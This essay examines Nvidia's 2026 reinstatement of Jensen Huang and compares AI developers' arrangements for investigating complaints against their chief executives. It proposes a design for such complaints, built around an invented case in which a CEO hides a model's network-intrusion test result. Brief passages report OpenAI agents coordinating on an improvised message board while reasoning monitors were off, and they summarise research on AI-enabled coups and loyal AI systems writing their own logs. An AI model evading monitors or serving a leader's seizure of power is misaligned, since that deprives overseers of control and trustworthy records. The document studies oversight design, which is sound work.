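Huang had led Nvidia since founding it in 1993. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that he had had a close relationship with a businesswoman who US intelligence officials believed was passing information to Beijing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean American ex-prosecutor to lead Nvidia probe into Jensen Huang*. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. Beijing has denied the allegation, and Huang later told lawmakers he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence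 asset.

On 8 November Huang admitted to employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and promised to cooperate with an inquiry that the board announced the same day. A committee of independent directors would oversee it with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. It also said it had confidence in Huang, NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Probe Gets An Outside Investigator* reported. Nvidia's shares were falling, so the directors had a reason to reassure investors, but they did so before hiring anyone to examine the evidence.

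Two days later the independent directors chose Joon Kim, a partner at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Kim is a former acting US attorney in Manhattan who co-led the 2021 investigation into sexual harassment by Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Cuomo resigned after that report. A former prosecutor at another firm called Kim a "phenomenal choice" in Business Standard's *Nvidia hires Wachtell lawyer Joon Kim to lead probe involving CEO Huang*. Kim has a record of reaching unwelcome conclusions, but his firm is best known for mergers and for defending companies in high-stakes disputes.

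The board accepted Huang's resignation as president, chief executive and director on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair. Neither Nvidia's announcement nor its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, gave a reason for the resignation.

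On 17 November Jones told investors that the directors had accepted the resignation unanimously and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). Six days later the same board voted unanimously to reinstate him as chief executive and as a director.

NVIDIA gave the board's reasons for Huang's return in its announcement of 23 November. After several discussions with him, the directors were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They were confident, based on information from senior US officials, that his return posed no risk to national security, and they considered it to be in the interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. The committee's investigation would "proceed to conclusion".

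The directors had a defensible business case. Nvidia had earned $89 billion from data centres in one quarter, much of it through relationships Huang had built over three decades. Its shares fell by as much as 14 per cent the morning after he resigned and rose 31.5 per cent the day he returned. No published finding showed that he had broken the law. If the board had kept him out for months and then cleared him, it would have done shareholders considerable harm.

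But the directors did not explain what had changed since 17 November. They had never given a reason for his departure, so outsiders could not tell whether that reason still applied. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*, Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps to manage pension funds holding about five million Nvidia shares, complained of a "total 180 without any explanation". Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School objected in the same report that the board had "reached its verdict before the evidence is in", since the inquiry into what Huang had told the company was still open.

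Her objection applies especially to the members of the investigating committee. They were directors and the vote was unanimous, so they had apparently declared themselves satisfied with Huang's candour while their lawyers were still investigating him. If Kim later finds that Huang was not candid, they will have to admit they misjudged him. They could have abstained, or the board could have made his return conditional on the inquiry's result.

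The announcement said only that the committee consisted of independent directors and did not name them, which makes it hard for shareholders to check for ties like those that mattered in the Oracle case. Stock exchange tests of independence cover employment, family relationships and payments, but a director can pass them after decades of working with the same founder. Before Huang's return, governance experts had said that the board, with so many long-serving directors and no chair until that month, would have to show it could act independently.

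### The White House and the board

President Donald Trump said on 16 November that he "would not mind" seeing Huang reinstated, and repeated his support four days later. After the decision, he told CNBC that he had spoken to the board and "convinced them," according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. The board has described the government's contribution as information about security risks. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have supplied information while the president applied pressure.

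Asking the government about a national security risk was sensible, because a law firm cannot find out what the intelligence agencies know. But the SEC and the Justice Department were also investigating Nvidia, on subjects from its accounting to the alleged smuggling of its chips. dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO Amid National Security Clearance* reported Trump's announcement that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The case had begun only weeks earlier, and the announcement covered only what investigators had found so far.

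Trump also had a personal interest, having invested in Nvidia, according to Business Standard. Kakabadse warned that a company becomes politically dependent when its chief executive relies on an endorsement from the government that grants its export licences, and that a later administration could withdraw the endorsement. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School saw no sign that the board had secured the support of its largest shareholders.

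The Energy Department had revoked Huang's security clearance for work with its laboratories when he resigned. Eleven days after his return, the energy secretary said there were "no plans" to restore it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. The clearance's absence shows that "no national security risk" was a narrower judgment than the phrase suggests. It does not show that officials considered him a danger, because the clearance gave him access to specific information he needed to design computers.

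### Who the new compliance chief answers to

During Huang's absence, Nvidia created a permanent board committee to oversee national security and export controls. It named Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. The company's existing security and trade compliance teams would report directly to this committee, and to Kress on day-to-day operations. The arrangement resembles the split between functional and administrative reporting in international organisations, and it gave the teams a superior without sales targets.

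When Nvidia reinstated Huang, it announced that it would also hire its first chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. A week later, on 30 November, it changed the plan so that the compliance chief would report to Huang and the board. A chief security officer and a vice-president for global intelligence and national security would also report to Huang. Nvidia did not explain the change when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*.

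The two plans differ more than their wording suggests, because stock exchange rules normally require a nominating committee to consist only of independent directors, while the full board includes Huang. A compliance chief who reports to Huang and to the board would therefore have him on both reporting lines. A report about the chief executive's own conduct would reach independent directors safely only if the compliance chief had the right to meet them without him.

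The revised plan still follows common practice in American companies, and it may well satisfy the federal Sentencing Guidelines, because the compliance chief would have access to the board. A compliance officer also needs the chief executive's support to stop a profitable shipment. Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, called reporting to both the chief executive and the board "perfectly normal" and said the critical question was which of them could hire, dismiss and set the pay of the compliance chief. Nvidia had not answered that question by the end of November.

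John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expected the post to be more ceremonial than substantive. He suspected it might give Huang more freedom by making it look as if someone was monitoring him. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary export cases, in which an experienced compliance chief with a large staff could prevent real violations, but it is a fair worry about Huang's own conduct. Nvidia could have easily addressed that worry by keeping its original plan and adding a reporting line to Huang for everyday matters, as it had done for the two compliance teams under Kress.

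### The late quarterly report

On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time. It planned to file by 9 December, within the five-day extension. Nvidia had last missed such a deadline in 2006, when its audit committee and outside lawyers were reviewing its stock options, according to Mint's *Nvidia misses quarterly filing deadline for first time in 20 years*. That review led the company to restate its results.

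When Nvidia had to explain a late filing in December, it revealed much more about the inquiry than it had in earlier announcements. In November the company had described an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, which cast him as a possible victim. The December notice described an investigation into whether his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive had violated US law, Nvidia's code of conduct or its conflict-of-interest policy. The lawyers were also examining Huang's relationships with several employees, possible violations of export control rules, and the relationship between Ajay Puri, a former executive vice-president, and a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, a Nvidia customer.

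According to Mint, Nvidia's notice dated the investigation into possible violations to 8 November, so it may have covered Huang's compliance from the start, although the public announcements mentioned only the foreign threat. Head Topics' *Nvidia Delays 10-Q Amid Board Probe of CEO Huang* notes that the company had not previously named Huang or Puri as subjects. The committee may instead have widened the inquiry as new facts emerged, which would be to its credit. But if the directors already knew the full scope on 23 November, they reinstated Huang as chief executive without telling shareholders that his compliance with company rules was under investigation.

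Nvidia also disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. It said senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. Investors should no longer rely on the auditor PwC's favourable report on Nvidia's controls as of January, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly filing, admits management failings*. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in its published results.

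Internal auditors in Gramling and Schneider's experiment were reluctant to call a poor tone at the top a material weakness. Nvidia did so only after its chief executive had confessed in public and answered questions in Congress for two days. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that he had not told the board about his relationship with the Megaspeed executive. The company's rules had relied on executives to report their own conflicts, and nobody else was responsible for checking.

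The notice is awkward for the directors, who 11 days earlier had said they were satisfied with Huang's candour. They may have meant that he had been honest in their talks that month, which would be consistent with an earlier failure to report. But shareholders could not have learned of that failure from the November announcement.

### Timing, scope, publication and pressure

At both companies, the chief executive returned to work before the lawyers had finished investigating. The table compares the two inquiries, with Nvidia's as of early December 2026.

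| | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | 17 days after the decision to rehire Altman | 15 days before Huang's return |
| End of the inquiry | After three months | Still open |
| Accused's position during it | Chief executive, but not a director | Chief executive and director, apart from about 11 days |
| Subject | The dismissal and related management issues | Possible breaches of law and company policy, including export rules |
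| Overseen by | Two new directors | Independent directors, some of whom had long served with Huang |
| Published | The committee's summary | Announcements and a notice to the SEC, but no findings |
| Pressure to reinstate | Employees and investors | The president and the stock market |

OpenAI's inquiry examined the people who had dismissed Altman at least as closely as it examined him. That helped a board that wanted to avoid a repeat of the events around his dismissal, but it let the committee criticise the process without resolving the accusation against him. Nvidia's lawyers have a more conventional task, because they can compare Huang's conduct with written rules. If they find a breach, the directors will have to decide how to respond and will not be able to attribute everything to a loss of trust.

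Neither board managed to separate the decision about the chief executive's job from the question of what he had done. At OpenAI, the employees' threat to leave settled whether Altman would keep his job before anyone had investigated his conduct. Their letter showed how much they wanted him back, and perhaps how much their shares depended on him, but most of them could not have known what he had told the directors. Similarly, the rise in Nvidia's share price reflected investors' view of the company's prospects under Huang. Bebchuk thought the directors would probably feel vindicated by it.

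A paid leave of fixed length would have suited both cases better than a dismissal or resignation followed by a sudden return. Kress was already running Nvidia, and the committee could have asked Kim for an interim report within a few weeks on one urgent question, whether Huang had broken the company's disclosure rules. Employees and investors would probably have found it easier to wait for a set date than for an open-ended inquiry. However, a board under pressure might shorten the inquiry to meet the date. McDonald's seems to have cut its inquiry short even without a deadline.

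Because Nvidia must report to the SEC, its shareholders have received information that OpenAI's employees and investors never did. OpenAI was a private company in 2024 and could decide how much to publish about Altman. But a notice to a regulator covers only why a report is late. Nvidia has promised to complete the investigation, and the directors who reinstated Huang will largely control how much of Kim's findings anyone else can read.

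## What an AI developer could adopt for complaints against its leaders

Nvidia's directors did not need anyone's permission to reinstate Huang. The head of an international organisation, by contrast, answers to its member states, and in some agencies those states have agreed in advance who would investigate complaints against the head. An AI developer that wanted a similar rule would first have to find someone who has authority over its chief executive and does not depend on the chief executive.

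### Who can remove whom

Anthropic, which became a listed company on 19 November 2026, has the most complicated arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the founders helped choose the first ones. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

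Anthropic's seven founders control the election of the other three directors. Their jointly held company, Founder LLC, has a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders decides how that share is voted, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one vote in seven on that decision.

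The trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It could only replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss him. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive almost unanimously in 2023, so trustees might not prevail if they acted on a complaint that most of the staff disbelieved.

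Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School sees an advantage in limits of this kind. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he discussed an earlier version that let a large majority of investors end the trust, and he expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly disliked their plans. This may be healthy in a dispute over business strategy, but trustees dealing with misconduct sometimes have to reach an unpopular conclusion.

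Anthropic's board chair is its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she also sits on the committee that nominates directors, which stock exchange rules allow because the trust controls most of the board seats. A complaint about her brother should therefore go to someone else, such as the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, or the safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Some of these directors have money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that a charitable fund set up by Hastings was interested in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million.

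The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made this a condition of the state's agreement not to oppose the company's restructuring. On paper, the foundation could play the role that member states play in an international organisation. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, found that the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who sat only on the foundation's. Altman sits on both, and most of the people deciding whether to remove the company's directors would be those same directors.

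The Delaware attorney general required that, within a year, at least two directors of OpenAI's foundation not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He and Kolter are the directors best placed to receive a complaint about Altman.

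Kolter also chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. The committee has real power over models, but it cannot dismiss Altman. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so Kolter might have nobody to help him read a complaint.

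At Meta and xAI, the chief executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it listed its shares, according to The Straits Times. Directors at either company could vote to dismiss the chief executive, but he could then replace them.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of votes, but neither is its chief executive. The board could investigate Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and Google, as long as the founders did not object. A complaint about the head of Google DeepMind is easier to handle because Pichai and the board are both above him, much as the UN Secretary-General is above the head of UNICEF.

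| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace the directors | Main difficulty if the chief executive is accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | His sister chairs the board, and founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The foundation's board | Almost the same people sit on both boards, including the accused |
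| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin | The founders could protect him |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | The accused controls the board's election |
| xAI (SpaceX) | The board | Musk | The accused controls the board's election |

### A complaint about a withheld test result

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new model. Two researchers test whether it can break into a company's network without help, and it succeeds in 9 of 30 attempts, well above the developer's limit. An earlier version succeeded twice. The chief executive phones the head of testing and tells her to leave the new result out of her report to the internal group that advises on releases. The group sees only the earlier figure and recommends release. The chief executive approves it, and the model comes out a week later. The researchers notice that their result is missing from the published safety report and complain.

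The chief executive says the test was faulty because an engineer had left a password in the test network, which may well be true. Investigators would have to find out whether the test was valid, whether he gave the order, and what he believed when he gave it. Even if he was right about the password, he should probably have let the group see the result along with his explanation. Nobody recorded the call, so the case depends on test logs, drafts of the report, messages, and testimony from the head of testing, who works for him.

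### The complaint under the rules companies publish today

At OpenAI, the researchers could write to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's rules, they would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, whoever reads the complaint works under the chief executive. Anthropic also had a separate route to a director, but it was for reports about the officer, so the researchers might not realise they could use it to complain about the chief executive.

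OpenAI's assessment would depend partly on how the researchers described the problem. If they alleged that someone deliberately broke a safety policy, it would be a misconduct case. If they wrote only that the release decision did not take a test into account, Compliance could treat it as a safety concern and check whether the right decision-makers had the information. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's rules for releasing models, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Compliance could therefore correctly conclude that the decision-maker knew about the test, since he had hidden it from everyone else.

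Neither company's published rules name anyone who must decide whether to investigate the chief executive. California's SB 53 would help, since directors must receive a summary of such reports every quarter and the company need not show it to the accused. But the summary could arrive almost three months after the release. The directors would then have to agree on a special committee and find a law firm while the chief executive kept running the company.

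The company's engineers control the evidence and also work for him, and they could lose it by accident. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had communicated through an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain reports that the company wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding a crashed server. OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations in that incident. In the invented case, a routine deletion of old test files could erase the records of all 30 attempts before a law firm asked for them.

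The chief executive can also reorganise the teams that hold the evidence. In late July 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from its models, and divided the work among other teams, according to Politis' *Αναταράξεις στην OpenAI ενόψει της ιστορικής εισόδου στο χρηματιστήριο* (2026), a Greek-language article based on Financial Times reporting. Nothing suggests that this was related to a complaint. But a similar change during an investigation would give the witnesses new managers, and perhaps leave nobody responsible for their old files.

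If an investigation produced a report, several bodies might claim the right to decide on it. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could stop the model and the company's board could discipline Altman. At Anthropic, the independent directors, the full board and the trust would all have an interest. Neither company appears to have published a rule on who would receive the report or which directors would have to stay out of the vote.

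### A design agreed in advance

An AI developer could decide how to handle complaints against its leaders before anyone is accused. It would need an outside investigator under contract, fixed recipients for the report, and a rule on who steps aside. The six elements that UN investigators drafted for complaints against executive heads leave the preliminary assessment to an internal office. At an AI developer, the outside investigator should do that assessment too, because most companies have no internal investigators who report to anyone but management.

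The investigator could be a law firm working with a technical organisation that can rerun tests. A committee of independent directors would appoint both for a single term of perhaps five years and pay a fixed annual fee, so that they could open a case without requesting a budget. Neither could take other work from the company during the term. Management could not end the contract, and the committee could do so only with the consent of someone outside the board.

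That outsider would also be one of two people who receive every complaint about the chief executive and every final report. At Anthropic, the natural choices are the lead independent director and the chair of the trust. At OpenAI, they are Kolter and an independent director of the company. Because the two recipients belong to different bodies, neither can drop a case without the other knowing.

Once a case against the chief executive opens, he would give up authority over the model involved, the jobs of complainants and witnesses, and the systems that hold the evidence. A named deputy would take over these matters while the chief executive ran the rest of the company. His relatives, co-founders and anyone who took part in the release decision would not vote on the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive would also have to abstain when Founder LLC voted on directors.

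Test logs need protection before anyone files a complaint. Each day, the company could send the investigator a digital fingerprint of every log. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if the file is edited. The codes would not reveal the tests' contents, but they would let the investigator check later whether a file had been changed or removed. To recover a missing file, the company would also need a second copy, kept by an administrator who answers to the committee of independent directors.

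In the invented case, the investigator would receive the complaint on the first day, inform the two recipients, and copy the logs, drafts and messages before telling the chief executive. The technical partner would then remove the password and repeat the test, which might take a few days. If the model still succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, the directors could restrict it at once, before learning who had hidden the first result. If it succeeded in only 2, the public would be in much less danger, and the case would be about whether the chief executive should have been open with his advisers.

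The investigator would decide within ten working days whether to open a full case, then interview the chief executive once the evidence was secure and give him time to respond to the draft findings. The whole process might take two months. The table shows how each step differs from the current rules.

| Step | Under today's published rules | Under the proposed design | How the design could still fail |
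|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Company staff below the chief executive | Outside investigator, who informs two recipients | Staff do not know about the route or do not trust it |
| Assessment | Compliance or a safety officer | Outside investigator and technical partner | The technical partner lacks the skill or equipment to repeat the test |
| Opening | Nobody named | Outside investigator | The investigator hopes for work from the company after the contract ends |
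| Investigation | Company teams, or a law firm if directors choose one | Outside investigator, with protected copies of the logs | Nobody logged the test, or the order was only spoken |
| Decision | A manager, or directors without a published rule on conflicts | Independent directors, after those with ties step aside | Too few directors remain, or the founders replace them |

### Objections to the design

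Ambitious colleagues could use such a procedure to force out a chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, much of the material against Altman came from Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him, although this does not make it false or show her motive. The procedure makes a malicious complaint less rewarding, since the accused keeps most of his duties and the investigator can close the case without publicity. A leak shortly before a share sale could still do serious damage. The company could punish proven bad faith, but if it punished mistakes, few researchers would risk reporting a test they did not fully understand.

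Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter also worry that people appointed to guard a company's mission can achieve the opposite of what they intended. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to stop sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, overrode them the next year and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried thinks OpenAI's old board made a similar mistake, because Altman is still there and the directors most concerned about safety have gone. An investigation might not have changed the result, but findings they could show to employees would have put the directors in a stronger position than only saying they had lost trust.

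Two months is also a long time for a company that releases models every few weeks. It could decide about the model first, because repeating a test is much quicker than finding out what someone said on the phone. The Khan case took a long time partly because the states were still writing the procedure.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the investigator would see model designs that competitors want and security flaws that foreign governments could exploit. Choosing the investigator before any case begins gives the company time to vet a few named people and the government time to clear them for classified work. A chief executive could still claim that a particular test was too sensitive to show the investigator, so at least one independent director should have the clearance to check that claim.

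The company might also lose legal privilege. If the investigator reported to a trustee outside the company, an opponent in court could argue that the report was no longer confidential. One solution is to have the investigator write up the facts and the committee's own lawyers give separate legal advice, which would remain privileged. An opponent could then use the factual report against the company if the model later harmed someone. That risk is smaller than it looks, because privilege would not have protected the test logs anyway.

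The design is weakest against a controlling founder. Zuckerberg or Musk could elect new directors who would cancel the investigator's contract or consent to whatever the founder wanted, and outside shareholders could not stop him. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings.

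A founder-controlled AI developer could give directors staggered three-year terms, as Anthropic plans to do once most of its founders have left. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors on a staggered board early only for cause, which would give directors investigating a founder some protection until their terms end. The investigator's contract could also require them to tell a regulator if the company ended the contract during a case. But the founder would have to accept these limits voluntarily, and the founders most likely to need them may be the least willing to do so.

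### The White House accord

Outside bodies could make up for some of these weaknesses. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

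The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main terms. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
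- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The board committee could become the fixed recipient for complaints against leaders that most companies lack, because it hears auditors' findings directly, not through management's summaries. Anthropic's safety and risk committee and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably both do this. At Meta, however, the members would owe their seats to Zuckerberg, and the four layers include no test of independence.

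An external auditor would find the withheld result if the company hired them to compare the log of all tests with the published report, but not if it hired them only to check that it had a reporting procedure. The accord has no common government-appointed auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers covers complaints about executives. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a rule for such complaints could be added then.

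### Evaluators inside companies, and regulators

Evaluators who work inside a company might notice the missing result sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, and thezvi noted that Anthropic's prospectus repeats the promise. A METR evaluator with access like an employee's might have seen the nine successful attempts on the day of the test.

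But the evaluator needs the company's permission to be there, and the chief executive may be able to withdraw it. An evaluator with a duty of confidentiality may also have nobody outside management to tell. The company could let evaluators write to the two recipients at any time, and require those recipients' consent before ending an evaluator's access. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, at least one of whom says the reason was his contact with METR, suggests that the rules should also protect employees who speak to evaluators.

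Regulators have the most leverage over OpenAI, because part of it is a charity. Under the California memorandum, senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors, and it pays for experts to review such changes. A San Francisco court would settle disputes over these terms, so they bind OpenAI in a way the White House accord does not.

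The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about an investigation of its chief executive. Adding that duty would be a small change. OpenAI could give notice when a case opens, and again if it closes the case or changes the investigator. Meta and xAI have no charity above them, so an equivalent duty for them would need a new law.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a more extreme danger, in which the leaders of an AI project use its systems to seize power. They recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely.

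Their argument matters for complaints because they expect AI to replace people whose cooperation a leader now needs. In the invented case, the chief executive needed the head of testing to leave out the result, and two researchers noticed that it was missing. If AI systems loyal to him ran the tests and wrote the report, there might be no employee to complain, and an investigator would have to rely on logs that the same systems had written.
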